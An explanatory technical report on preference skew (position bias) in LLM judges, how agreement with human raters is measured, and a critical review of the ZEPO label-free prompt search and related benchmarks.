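# Preference skew in LLM judges and their agreement with human raters

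## What is a skewed judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to rate texts or choose the better of two. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, and researchers use them to score summaries and dialogue, mostly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A judge is useful only if its verdicts roughly match the ones people would give, and checking this normally requires the human labels that the judge was meant to replace.

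In *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) reported that judges whose choices split more evenly between the two options agree better with people. The split can be measured without human labels, so it might help estimate agreement when there are none. How useful it is depends on how "evenly" and "agree" are defined, and different definitions can change the results a lot.

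*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a comparison of two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. Both answers are bulleted lists that cover business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. The researchers instructed a stronger model, GPT-4, to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the answers, and finish with A, B or a tie. GPT-4 judged the pair in both orders, and each time it chose the answer shown first as the more detailed.

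The 2024 claim is about this format, which is called *pairwise comparison*. The main alternative is to give the judge one text at a time and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10.

### One judge, ten pairs

In this invented example, a judge compares ten pairs of summaries. Each pair has a text X and a text Y, and the judge sees every pair twice, once with X in slot A and once with Y in slot A. The last two columns show which text is longer and which one people preferred.

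| Pair | Verdict, X in slot A | Verdict, Y in slot A | Text chosen | Longer text | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | X both times | X | X |
| 2 | A | B | X both times | X | X |
| 3 | A | B | X both times | X | Y |
| 4 | B | A | Y both times | Y | Y |
| 5 | B | A | Y both times | Y | Y |
| 6 | B | A | Y both times | X | Y |
| 7 | A | A | X, then Y | X | X |
| 8 | A | A | X, then Y | X | Y |
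| 9 | A | A | X, then Y | Y | X |
| 10 | B | B | Y, then X | Y | X |

The judge chose slot A in 12 of the 20 verdicts. This share, 12/20 = 0.6, is the *decision rate*, p. *Skew* is the distance of the decision rate from one half, |p − 0.5|, which here is 0.1.

The decision rate is meaningful only because each text appears in slot A as often as in slot B. If a strong chatbot's answers were always in slot A and a weak one's always in slot B, even a perfect judge would have a decision rate near 1. With enough pairs, assigning texts to slots at random works as well as running both orders.

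Zhou and colleagues call a judge "fairer" the closer its choices come to an even split. With two options, their fairness score is −|p − 0.5|, the negative of skew, so *preference fairness* means only the absence of skew. It does not measure how a judge treats social groups or how good its verdicts are, and a judge that chose by flipping a coin would count as perfectly fair.

The judge in the table has an *order effect* (many papers call it position bias), meaning that it leans towards one slot whatever text is there. On pairs 7, 8 and 9 it chose the first slot both times, and on pair 10 it chose the second slot both times. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the texts swap places, so here it is 4/10. Flips towards the first slot and flips towards the second add up in the flip rate but cancel in the skew. If the judge had chosen the first slot both times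 on two of those pairs and the second slot both times on the other two, the flip rate would still be 0.4 but the skew would be zero. When skew and flip rate are calculated from the same verdicts and there are no ties, the skew therefore cannot exceed half the flip rate.

That last fact can be used to check published figures. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks and defined position bias exactly as skew is defined above. For Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, it reports a position bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189 on the same benchmark, but no single tie-free set of verdicts can produce both. This may be partly because the two figures come from separate runs, and ties may also contribute. If a judge declares a tie on 20% of pairs and splits the rest evenly, A wins 40% of all comparisons, so |P(A) − 0.5| is 0.1 even though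 the judge has no lean. Ties therefore have to be excluded from the denominator for skew to measure lean correctly.

The judge chose the longer text in 14 of its 20 verdicts, or 70%, while people chose it in five of the ten pairs. If the people's choices reflect quality, the judge has a *text-feature bias*, meaning it favours a property of the text, such as length, formatting or authorship, more than quality warrants. The judge's preference for longer text doesn't show in the decision rate, because the longer text is in slot A exactly half the time.

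Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a statistical model that makes the difference easy to see. In their model the log-odds that a judge prefers candidate i to candidate j are

s_i − s_j + a·b

where s_i and s_j are the judge's underlying scores for the two candidates, b is the judge's order effect, and a is +1 when i comes first and −1 when i comes second. Swapping the texts reverses the sign of the last term, so running both orders exposes b. A taste for long answers sits inside the scores s, and no amount of swapping will reveal it there. Finding it takes some outside standard of quality.

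Sometimes an experimenter can design a test so that the correct preference is known in advance. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a rephrased copy of the list. The padded answer contained nothing new, so a judge that preferred it had made a mistake. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. Usually, though, the judge is compared with human ratings, and the raters may like long answers too.

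### Percentages, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest measure of *human agreement* is the share of pairs on which the judge and people choose the same text. The judge in the table matches people on seven of ten pairs when X is in slot A, so agreement is 70%. Agreement is also 70% when Y is in slot A, although some of the matching pairs differ.

Two raters who choose at random will agree fairly often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, using how often each rater gives each label:

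κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With X in slot A, the judge chose X six times out of ten and people chose X five times. If their choices were independent, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the pairs. They actually agreed on 0.7, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

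Correcting for chance can greatly change the measured agreement. The standard loader for RewardBench, one of the benchmarks described below, puts the better answer in slot A every time. A judge that always answered A would therefore agree with the labels 100% of the time. A judge that chose A on 95 of 100 pairs would show 95% agreement, but since the label is always A, chance agreement is also 95%, and kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions to avoid this and got kappas between 0.616 and 0.898 for their 21 judges.

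Ties complicate measuring agreement at least as much as chance does. A common rule, which Zheng and colleagues used, is to run the judge on both orders of each pair and count the pair as a tie if the verdict flips. Under that rule, the judge in the table has six decisions and four ties, while the people in the example never called a tie. The same verdicts that gave 70% agreement earlier now give 5/10, or 50%, if ties count as disagreements, and 5/6, or 83%, if ties are dropped.

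Counting or dropping ties changes real results just as much. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human labellers 66% of the time with ties counted and 85% with ties dropped. Two humans agreed with each other 63% and 81% of the time, respectively. Part of the rise is due to chance, since random guessing scores about 33% with three labels and 50% with two. Dropping ties also shrank the GPT-4 comparison from 1,343 votes to 859. The paper's much-quoted figure of over 80% agreement excludes ties.

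Dropping ties inflates the measured agreement of a judge with a strong order effect, because comparisons where its verdict flips when the answers are swapped count as ties and are then removed. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time and Claude-v1 53% when ties were counted. With ties dropped, the figures were 87% and 84%. But that left only 48% of Claude-v1's comparisons (1,475 of 3,062), compared with 63% of GPT-4's (1,944 of 3,066).

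A judge that rarely declares a tie has the opposite problem. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on Arena data, in random order, and it called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. The paper compared it with a scoring method based on "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. GPT-4.1 matched people on more of the clear wins (2,298 against 1,862), but it also chose the loser more often (1,102 against 817). Among cases where both the person and the automatic method named a winner, agreement is about 68% for GPT-4.1 and 70% for the nugget method, so which one looks better depends on how ties are counted.

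Ties probably also explain a good part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa that Norman and colleagues report on MT-Bench. Raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute this to chance, but the arithmetic does not support that. Their top judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a raw agreement of 0.849. With chance agreement at one third, the figure the paper gives, kappa should be about 0.77, but the reported value is 0.511. A kappa of 0.511 would need raw agreement of about 0.67, close to what GPT-4 scored in 2023 with ties counted. The paper's raw figure excludes ties, and its kappa seems to include them.

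Many benchmarks hold human scores for single texts and not choices between pairs. The usual measure there is the *Spearman correlation*, which compares two rankings. Suppose people rank five summaries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A judge compares every pair among the five, and ordering the summaries by number of wins gives ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Take the difference between the two ranks for each summary, square it and add up: 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. With n texts the formula is

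ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

so here ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

Spearman correlations also depend on whether single texts or whole systems are being ranked. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) proposed an automatic score for chatbot replies. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.42 for single replies, but 1.0 when the ratings were averaged for each system and the systems were ranked. Averaging cancels a lot of noise, and there are only a few systems to rank. The same judge could easily have a correlation of 0.4 on single texts and 0.9 on systems.

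### The benchmarks and the people behind them

To test a judge, researchers need texts that already have trusted labels. A set of these texts is called a *meta-evaluation benchmark* because it is used to test the judge rather than the texts. The evidence on skew comes from about nine such benchmarks, whose labels vary considerably in kind and quality.

Zhou and colleagues used human quality scores from SummEval, Newsroom and TopicalChat. For SummEval, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) took the summaries that 16 models wrote of each of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written papers on summarization scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and graded scores. The experts initially agreed less than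 the crowd workers, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49. The experts then reviewed the scores that differed most, with each other's scores visible, and their alpha rose to 0.71. It is hard to know how much of that rise came from correcting mistakes and how much from the experts drifting towards a shared average, a concern that *SummEval* also raises.

Average crowd scores were almost uncorrelated with average expert scores. In one summary, a palace guard's fall "was caught on camera camera camera"; the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and the crowd gave it 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues used the expert scores to test automatic metrics, so "human agreement" in their results means agreement with three specialists who had compared their ratings.

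*Newsroom* (2018) is a collection of 1.3 million articles with summaries, but its human ratings cover only 60 articles. Seven systems summarized each of these, for a total of 420 summaries. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each summary for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence. *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning* (2020) reused these ratings and treated the mean of the three as the true score. The human evaluation section of *Newsroom* reports each system's average scores but not how closely the raters agreed, an omission that matters given SummEval's results with crowd workers.

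The TopicalChat scores come from Mehri and Eskenazi, who collected six possible next replies for each of 60 conversations, 360 in all. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, three per reply, after a trial round and a discussion that led to changes in the instructions. The average Spearman correlation between raters ranged from 0.49 for whether a reply sounded natural to 0.72 for overall quality. The correlation for overall quality was higher partly because it was not hard in 2020 to tell human replies from machine ones. People wrote two of the six replies, and those averaged 4.25 and 4.80 out of 5, while the four machine replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.76.

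The next set of benchmarks records preferences between chatbot answers. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, people agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. On the second turn, the figures were 67% and 82%.

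The way the paper computes agreement lets a judge beat the human-human figure just by siding with the majority, so GPT-4's 85% is not strong evidence that it judges better than people do. Suppose three people vote A, A and B on a question. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human-human agreement is 1/3, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people and scores 2/3. A fairer ceiling for a judge is how often individual labellers agree with the majority vote, which is 90% on the first turn without ties.

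Chatbot Arena gathers votes from the public. A user types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes before learning which models they were. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked the quality of the votes by having experts judge samples of the same contests. Users and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo faced the much weaker Llama-2-13B, and 79.4% when it faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. Human agreement depends partly on how closely matched the models are, so a figure from one mix of models does not carry over to another.

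PandaLM also records human preferences between answers from models trained to follow instructions, but it is narrow. After preprocessing, Cai and colleagues had five candidate models from PandaLM, six from MT-Bench and 20 from Chatbot Arena. With only five or six models, comparing rankings gives a coarse measure of agreement. Swapping two neighbours among five models lowers a Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.9, while the same swap among 20 barely changes it.

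The remaining benchmarks have labels closer to correctness. LLMBar pairs an output that follows an instruction with one that does not, and in some pairs the wrong output is more attractive. JudgeBench, as Norman and colleagues describe it, has 350 pairs in areas such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness rather than taste. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer across general instruction-following tasks, and its labels fall somewhere between correctness and taste.

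The highest score a judge can reach depends on the kind of label. On MT-Bench, two people agree only about 80% of the time, even with ties excluded, so no judge can get close to 100%. JudgeBench labels are based on which answer is correct, so a judge that works out the right answer can in principle match every label.

They also change what the judge has to do, because agreeing with people is different from being correct. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the correct total for a book purchase was $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, as judge, declared $295 correct, although it answered $280 when given only the question. A person in a hurry might well have voted for $295 too, and a preference benchmark would then record agreement even though both answers are wrong. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the shortfall in agreement between users and experts to users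 who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

A judge can do well at one target and badly at the other. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together, so small differences change their ranks there. But Llama's raw agreement also fell, from 84% on MT-Bench to 66% on JudgeBench, where random guessing would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement rose from 85% to 96%.

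## Where does the claim come from?

The claim that balanced judges agree better with people comes from one short paper, which Zhou and colleagues posted in June 2024 and presented that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Their judges were Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, open models that were small even then.

The claim's starting point appeared in an earlier paper from the same Cambridge lab. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied judges that score one text at a time and found that these judges spread their scores differently from people. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried rescaling the judge's probabilities to match the human spread. For coherence, this lowered the average error from 1.62 points to 1.16 on a set of stories, but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. They concluded that the judge and the human raters had different standards,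 which adjusting the overall spread could not fix.

Even that attempt needed human scores, since nobody knows in advance how many summaries deserve a 4. In pairwise comparison, the target is for the judge to choose each slot equally often, which requires no labels. Liu and colleagues pointed this out, and the 2024 paper on fairness built a method on it.

### Rewording the question

Zhou and colleagues began with one hand-written instruction and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase it. Each paraphrase went into the same template, which contained the source article, summary A, summary B, the instruction and a space for the answer. The judge's verdict was the letter, A or B, that it gave the higher probability, so there were no ties. The researchers used PairS, a sorting method from Liu and colleagues, to turn the verdicts into a ranking, then compared the ranking with the human scores using Spearman correlation.

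Changing the wording changed both the decision rate and the correlation, even though the paraphrases were supposed to mean the same thing. The correlations ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Plotted against the decision rate, they formed a hump that Zhou and colleagues describe as "nearly perfectly fitted" by a quadratic curve, with its peak close to an even split:

agreement ≈ c − k(p − 0.5)²

Here c is the agreement of a balanced prompt and k sets how quickly agreement falls as the judge leans further towards one slot. A lean can lower agreement because, on close pairs, it overrides the judge's assessment of the texts. Since the loss grows with the square of the skew, halving the skew removes three quarters of the loss, but going from 0.02 to 0.01 gains almost nothing because the loss is already tiny.

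The decision rates in the plot run from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, so the most skewed wordings seem to have leaned towards B, the second slot. The plot therefore supports that side of the hump better, and gives little evidence about prompts that lean heavily towards A.

Zhou and colleagues then compared fairness with three other signals that need no human labels:

- *Confidence* measures how lopsided the judge's probabilities for A and B are on each comparison, averaged over all comparisons.
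- *Context-free confidence* is the same measurement with "N/A" in place of the texts, so it reflects only the instruction.
- *Calibration* is −|average of (log p_A − log p_B)|, where p_A and p_B are the judge's probabilities for the two letters on one comparison. It is best when the average is zero.

Calibration is close to fairness, but calibration is based on average probabilities and fairness on counts of decisions. Suppose a judge slightly favours A in nine comparisons, with a log difference of 0.1 each time, and clearly favours B in the tenth, with a log difference of −0.9. The average is zero, so the judge is perfectly calibrated even though it chose A nine times out of ten.

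Across the different wordings, fairness had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with human agreement, compared with 0.75 for calibration, 0.36 for context-free confidence and −0.25 for ordinary confidence. Only the correlations for fairness and calibration were statistically significant, so a judge's confidence in its verdicts was little or no help in predicting whether people would share them.

The paper doesn't give the number of wordings, but the significance levels narrow it down. The correlation of 0.75 was significant at the 0.1% level, and the correlation of 0.36 was not significant at the 10% level. If all four signals used the same wordings, there must have been about 16 to 22. With 20 wordings, the 95% interval is roughly 0.87 to 0.98 for fairness and 0.45 to 0.90 for calibration. Fairness is probably the better signal in this experiment, but the gap could be much smaller than it looks.

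The wordings also appear to be variations on a single instruction, so a correlation of 0.95 among them does not mean that skew would predict agreement equally well across different tasks or models. Zhou and colleagues write that more skewed instructions "always" lower agreement. This slightly overstates their own results, since a rank correlation below 1 means that at least one pair of wordings did not follow this pattern.

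### How ZEPO chooses a prompt

If balanced prompts agree better with people, a search for balance should find better prompts without any human labels. Zhou and colleagues called their search ZEPO, for Zero-shot Evaluation-oriented Prompt Optimization. "Zero-shot" here means that it uses no labelled examples. It works as follows:

1. Start with a hand-written instruction, for example one that asks which summary is more coherent.
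2. Ask GPT-3.5 for five "diverse and creative" paraphrases.
3. Run the judge with each paraphrase on a set of unlabelled pairs, and record how often it chooses each option.
4. Give each paraphrase a fairness score, and keep the one with the highest.
5. Paraphrase that one in turn, and stop after five rounds.

Taken literally, the published algorithm picks the best of the five new paraphrases in each round without comparing it with the instruction they rephrase. A round could therefore make the skew worse, but this should be uncommon with five paraphrases to choose from, unless the prompt is already well balanced.

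The fairness score for J options is

fair = −(1/J) Σ |1/J − p_j|

where p_j is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose option j. With two options, the shares are p and 1 − p. Each is the same distance from one half, so the sum is 2|p − 0.5|, and dividing by two gives −|p − 0.5|. The best possible score is zero.

The paper gives the scores of five instructions before and after the search. Converting them to splits shows how skewed the original prompts were:

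| Quality judged | Score before | Split before | Score after | Split after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.288 | 79/21 | −0.007 | 51/49 |
| Fluency | −0.417 | 92/8 | −0.018 | 52/48 |
| Consistency | −0.295 | 80/20 | −0.012 | 51/49 |
| Relevance | −0.3625 | 86/14 | −0.0003 | 50/50 |
| Informativeness | −0.217 | 72/28 | −0.001 | 50/50 |

The score does not show the direction of the preference, so 79/21 could favour either slot. The paper also does not report which of the two judges produced these numbers. Still, if a judge picks the same slot 92% of the time when asked about fluency, the summaries themselves have very little effect on its choices.

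For each instruction, the search used 2,400 comparisons on SummEval, 840 on Newsroom and 1,200 on TopicalChat. With 2,400 random comparisons, chance typically moves the decision rate by about 0.01. The difference between final scores of −0.012 and −0.0003 is therefore mostly noise, and it would hardly matter under a quadratic curve anyway.

The sample sizes also suggest what kind of bias the score can detect. SummEval had 240 comparisons for each of 10 articles, which is the number of ordered pairs that 16 summaries can form (16 × 15). Newsroom had 42 for each of 20 articles, which is the number that seven summaries can form (7 × 6). If the search did use every pair in both orders, any preference between the texts cancels out exactly, and the skew can come only from a preference for one slot. TopicalChat doesn't fit this pattern, since six replies would form 30 ordered pairs and the search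 used only 20 per conversation.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly on their code page, *zepo*, that with enough random comparisons the method can ideally reduce position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference bias "in one goal". That is plausible for position bias. But the decision rate does not reveal a preference for longer text, as in the ten-pair example earlier, or a judge's preference for its own writing. A judge with either bias could get a perfect score from ZEPO, which would give no reason to change the prompt. Rewording the prompt might still happen to reduce these biases, and Zhou, Wan and colleagues invite other researchers to study how far it does.

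### How much agreement improved

The table shows the Spearman correlations with human scores that Zhou and colleagues reported for the original prompts and for those that ZEPO found.

| Benchmark and quality | Mistral, original | Mistral, ZEPO | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, ZEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom, coherence | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Newsroom, relevance | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
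| Newsroom, informativeness | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Newsroom, fluency | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| TopicalChat, naturalness | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| TopicalChat, engagement | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
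| TopicalChat, overall quality | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Across the eight rows for Newsroom and SummEval, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3. The paper reports these gains as 17% and 10%, which are the differences in correlation multiplied by 100. In relative terms, Mistral's average nearly doubled and Llama-3's rose by 28%.

One of the 22 comparisons got worse (Mistral on Newsroom relevance), one did not change (Llama-3 on SummEval consistency), and Mistral's gain on naturalness was only 0.01. Changes this small may well be noise. When Liu and colleagues ran the PairS ranking ten times with Mistral and different random seeds, its correlations for coherence had standard deviations of 0.009 on SummEval and 0.016 on Newsroom. Most of ZEPO's gains are far larger, but the ZEPO paper doesn't report repeated searches, and a different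 set of paraphrases could produce different results.

SummEval's consistency scores are also awkward for testing pairwise judges. Liu and colleagues note that 86.7% of the summaries have the top score of 5, so human scores are tied in most pairs and there is no human preference for the judge to match.

On TopicalChat, Mistral's average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.23. For Llama-3, the paper reports a rise from 0.05 to 0.30, but the original correlations of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.14 average 0.08. The first two average 0.05, so the reported average may omit the third. The mistake was already in the June version by Zhou and colleagues and remains in the published one. With the correct baseline, the gain is about 0.21 instead of 0.25, which is still larger than either average gain on the summaries.

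A judge that no longer favors one slot may still be poor at recognizing fluent writing. The fluency prompt's split went from 92/8 to 52/48, but the correlations for SummEval fluency after the search were still only 0.13 and 0.25, the lowest in the summary results for each model.

ZEPO also did not clearly beat the simpler option of asking for a score, because its whole advantage came from Newsroom. Over the eight summary rows, ZEPO averaged 0.35 with Mistral, compared with 0.31 for G-Eval, a method that averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. With Llama-3, ZEPO averaged 0.45, compared with 0.35 for plain scoring. On SummEval alone, ZEPO averaged 0.26 and G-Eval 0.27 with Mistral, while ZEPO and plain scoring both averaged about 0.34 with Llama-3.

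### Averaging over both orders

There is a more direct way to remove a slot lean. Show the judge each pair in both orders, average the probabilities it gives each text, and choose the text with the higher average. This leaves the instruction unchanged, so it can help separate the effect of the lean from the effect of the wording. Zhou and colleagues tested it with Llama-3 on Newsroom:

| Quality | Original prompt | ZEPO | Averaging | ZEPO and averaging |
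|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Averaging alone beat ZEPO on all four qualities. This is the best evidence in the paper that the judge's lean toward one slot was itself reducing agreement with human raters, because averaging doesn't change the instruction. Adding ZEPO to averaging gained another 0.03, mostly from informativeness.

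Averaging also took fewer comparisons at this scale. For Newsroom's 60 rated articles, running every pair in both orders takes 60 × 42 = 2,520 comparisons. A ZEPO search tests 25 paraphrases on 840 comparisons each, or 21,000 for each quality. But the search runs only once, while averaging requires running every later comparison twice. A developer who planned to run millions of comparisons with the same prompt might reasonably prefer ZEPO.

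The results on SummEval coherence are harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. After averaging, the decision rates for different wordings all fell between about 0.495 and 0.510, yet their correlations with human scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.43. That spread of 0.17 is about as large as ZEPO's gain for Llama-3 on the same task, from 0.24 to 0.40. Wording affects agreement in ways largely unrelated to the slots.

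Zhou and colleagues see a similar quadratic curve in these points and conclude that fairer preferences still lead to better agreement. This is implausible. If the reported coherence scores apply to Llama-3, reducing the skew from 0.288 to 0.007 coincided with a gain of 0.16 in correlation, which implies a k of about 2. At that value, a skew of 0.01 should lower the correlation by only 0.0002. To explain a drop of 0.17 at the same skew, k would have to be about 1,700, hundreds of times larger.

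The remaining skew also probably doesn't measure bias. Averaging the probabilities over both orders makes the judge prefer the same text whichever slot it is in. A decision rate of 0.51 then mostly reflects which texts happened to be labeled A, and chance could easily produce a deviation of that size in 2,400 comparisons. If the plot used every ordered pair, the rate should be exactly 0.5 apart from numerical ties, so it may have used a different sample. With so few wordings, a curve through such points could appear by chance.

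### Was it the balance or the wording?

ZEPO changes the judge's instruction, so a rise in agreement after the search could come from the new balance, from better wording or from both. The paraphrases were less equivalent than the paper suggests. The original relevance prompt had about 120 words, including warnings against leaving out key facts and adding unsupported ones. The version that ZEPO chose has about 40 words and no such warnings, and the judge is asked for the summary that "closely matches the main points of the article using similar language". The coherence prompt changed less, but "accurately captures the key information" became "efficiently conveys the main details".

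Better prompt wording could plausibly raise agreement and reduce skew at once. When a small model cannot tell which of two summaries is better, it may choose the letter it tends to produce anyway. A shorter or clearer question could help it tell them apart, so that its verdicts depend more on the texts. The lower skew would be a symptom of this improvement, but it could still help identify the better prompt. Forcing the same judge to choose each slot half the time, however, would recover only part of the gain in agreement.

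The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations for ZEPO. One could separate them by keeping the instruction fixed and moving the probability threshold for choosing A until the split was even, or by comparing prompts with the same skew but different wording. The averaging test comes closest, and it suggests that both explanations are partly right. Removing the skew helped a lot on Newsroom without any change in wording, and wording still mattered on SummEval after the skew was gone.

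The main results also lack a simple control, because they compare the chosen prompt only with the original and not with a random paraphrase. If the original was unusually bad, almost any paraphrase would have improved on it.

There is some evidence that it was unusually bad, at least for Mistral. Three months earlier, Liu and colleagues had tested the same version of Mistral on the same eight summary tasks, and both papers give identical correlations for plain scoring and for G-Eval. Their pairwise results are very different:

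| Pairwise method, Mistral 7B | Newsroom average | SummEval average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt in the ZEPO paper | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| ZEPO | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| PairS, basic version | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| PairS, wider search | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The basic version of PairS merges sorted lists by always following the judge's current preference. The wider search keeps many possible rankings open and chooses the most probable. ZEPO runs on PairS, and Zhou and colleagues also use PairS as the baseline for ZEPO. They report only half the average correlation that Liu and colleagues had reported for PairS, and do not explain the difference. The most likely reason seems to be a different instruction, because these judges are so sensitive to wording, but the search settings may also have differed.

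The prompt that ZEPO found for Mistral performed slightly worse on average than the setup the lab already had. Zhou and colleagues write that ZEPO can "largely" recover the performance of pairwise judges, which fairly describes this result. Repairing a bad prompt without labels is useful, since a developer may not know that the prompt is bad. But the near-doubling of Mistral's correlation doesn't show that ZEPO improves on good prompts. There is no similar check on the gains for the other judge, Llama-3, because Liu and colleagues used Llama-2 instead.

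### Replications and later methods

As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the correlation study or the ZEPO search. Later work on prompts for judges has mostly gone back to using human labels and has not compared its methods with ZEPO.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, would have been a natural place for a comparison with ZEPO, because two of their four main tasks were SummEval and TopicalChat. Their search covers 12,960 combinations of eight prompt features, including the scoring scale, the number of examples and the order of the prompt's parts. It keeps the combinations that correlate best with human scores on half of the data and tests them on the other half. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B as judges, it improved on the standard MT-Bench prompt by an average of 29.4% in relative terms. Wen and colleagues compared it with several general-purpose prompt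 optimizers but not with ZEPO. Their main experiments score one text at a time, so there is no even split to aim for, but they also ran pairwise tests that could have included ZEPO.

*Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a prompt search for judges that also process images. The search shows the optimizing model up to ten of the judge's errors at a time, and finding those errors requires labels. The paper compares its method with three general-purpose optimizers, OPRO, APO and TextGrad. These newer methods may well find better prompts than ZEPO, but nobody has measured how much of their gain a label-free search for balanced preferences could have achieved.

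Newer judges can still be skewed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. These results suggest that Zhou and colleagues' starting point is relevant beyond two small models, but they do not show that rewording the prompt to balance the verdicts would improve agreement with human raters.

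A more recent experiment, in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), supports the observation that a prompt can shift a judge's decision rate, although its judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on single answers. The experiment varied the share of "yes" verdicts among the examples in the prompt, using two sets of questions about videos. When a quarter or half of the examples were "yes", the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. When most of the examples were "yes", the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one set and 83.0% on the other, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rates.

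Zhou and colleagues suggest that their fairness score could extend to any number of options. That works if the options are texts shown in random order, but not if they are verdicts with fixed meanings. In the video experiment, people accepted 56.5% of answers on one set and 63.5% on the other. ZEPO would have pushed the judge towards accepting 50%, which is too strict for both sets, and nobody could have known the right rate without human labels.

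## Why would skew lower agreement, and what does balance guarantee?

Zhou and colleagues justify aiming for an even split in one line, saying that with enough randomly sampled pairs, an unbiased judge's choices should be uniform "by the law of large numbers". That law only makes an observed share settle near its expected value, and the expected value is one half because the order is random. A judge that favors neither slot will be balanced, but many flaws are also compatible with balance.

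The paper presents the curve linking balance to agreement as an observation and does not derive it. The derivations below are original to this report. They ignore ties, and "agreement" means the share of pairs on which the judge and people choose the same text.

### The ceiling set by skew

Suppose people prefer the text in slot A on 50 of 100 pairs, and the judge chooses slot A on 70. Even if those 70 include all 50 that people chose, the other 20 must be disagreements, so agreement cannot exceed 80%. In the worst case, the judge chooses A on all 50 pairs where people prefer B, and agreement is 20%. For any decision rate p, as long as human preferences split evenly between the slots,

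|p − 0.5| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − 0.5|

Skew lowers the maximum possible agreement. It also raises the minimum, because a judge that nearly always answers A will agree with people by accident on many of the pairs where they prefer A.

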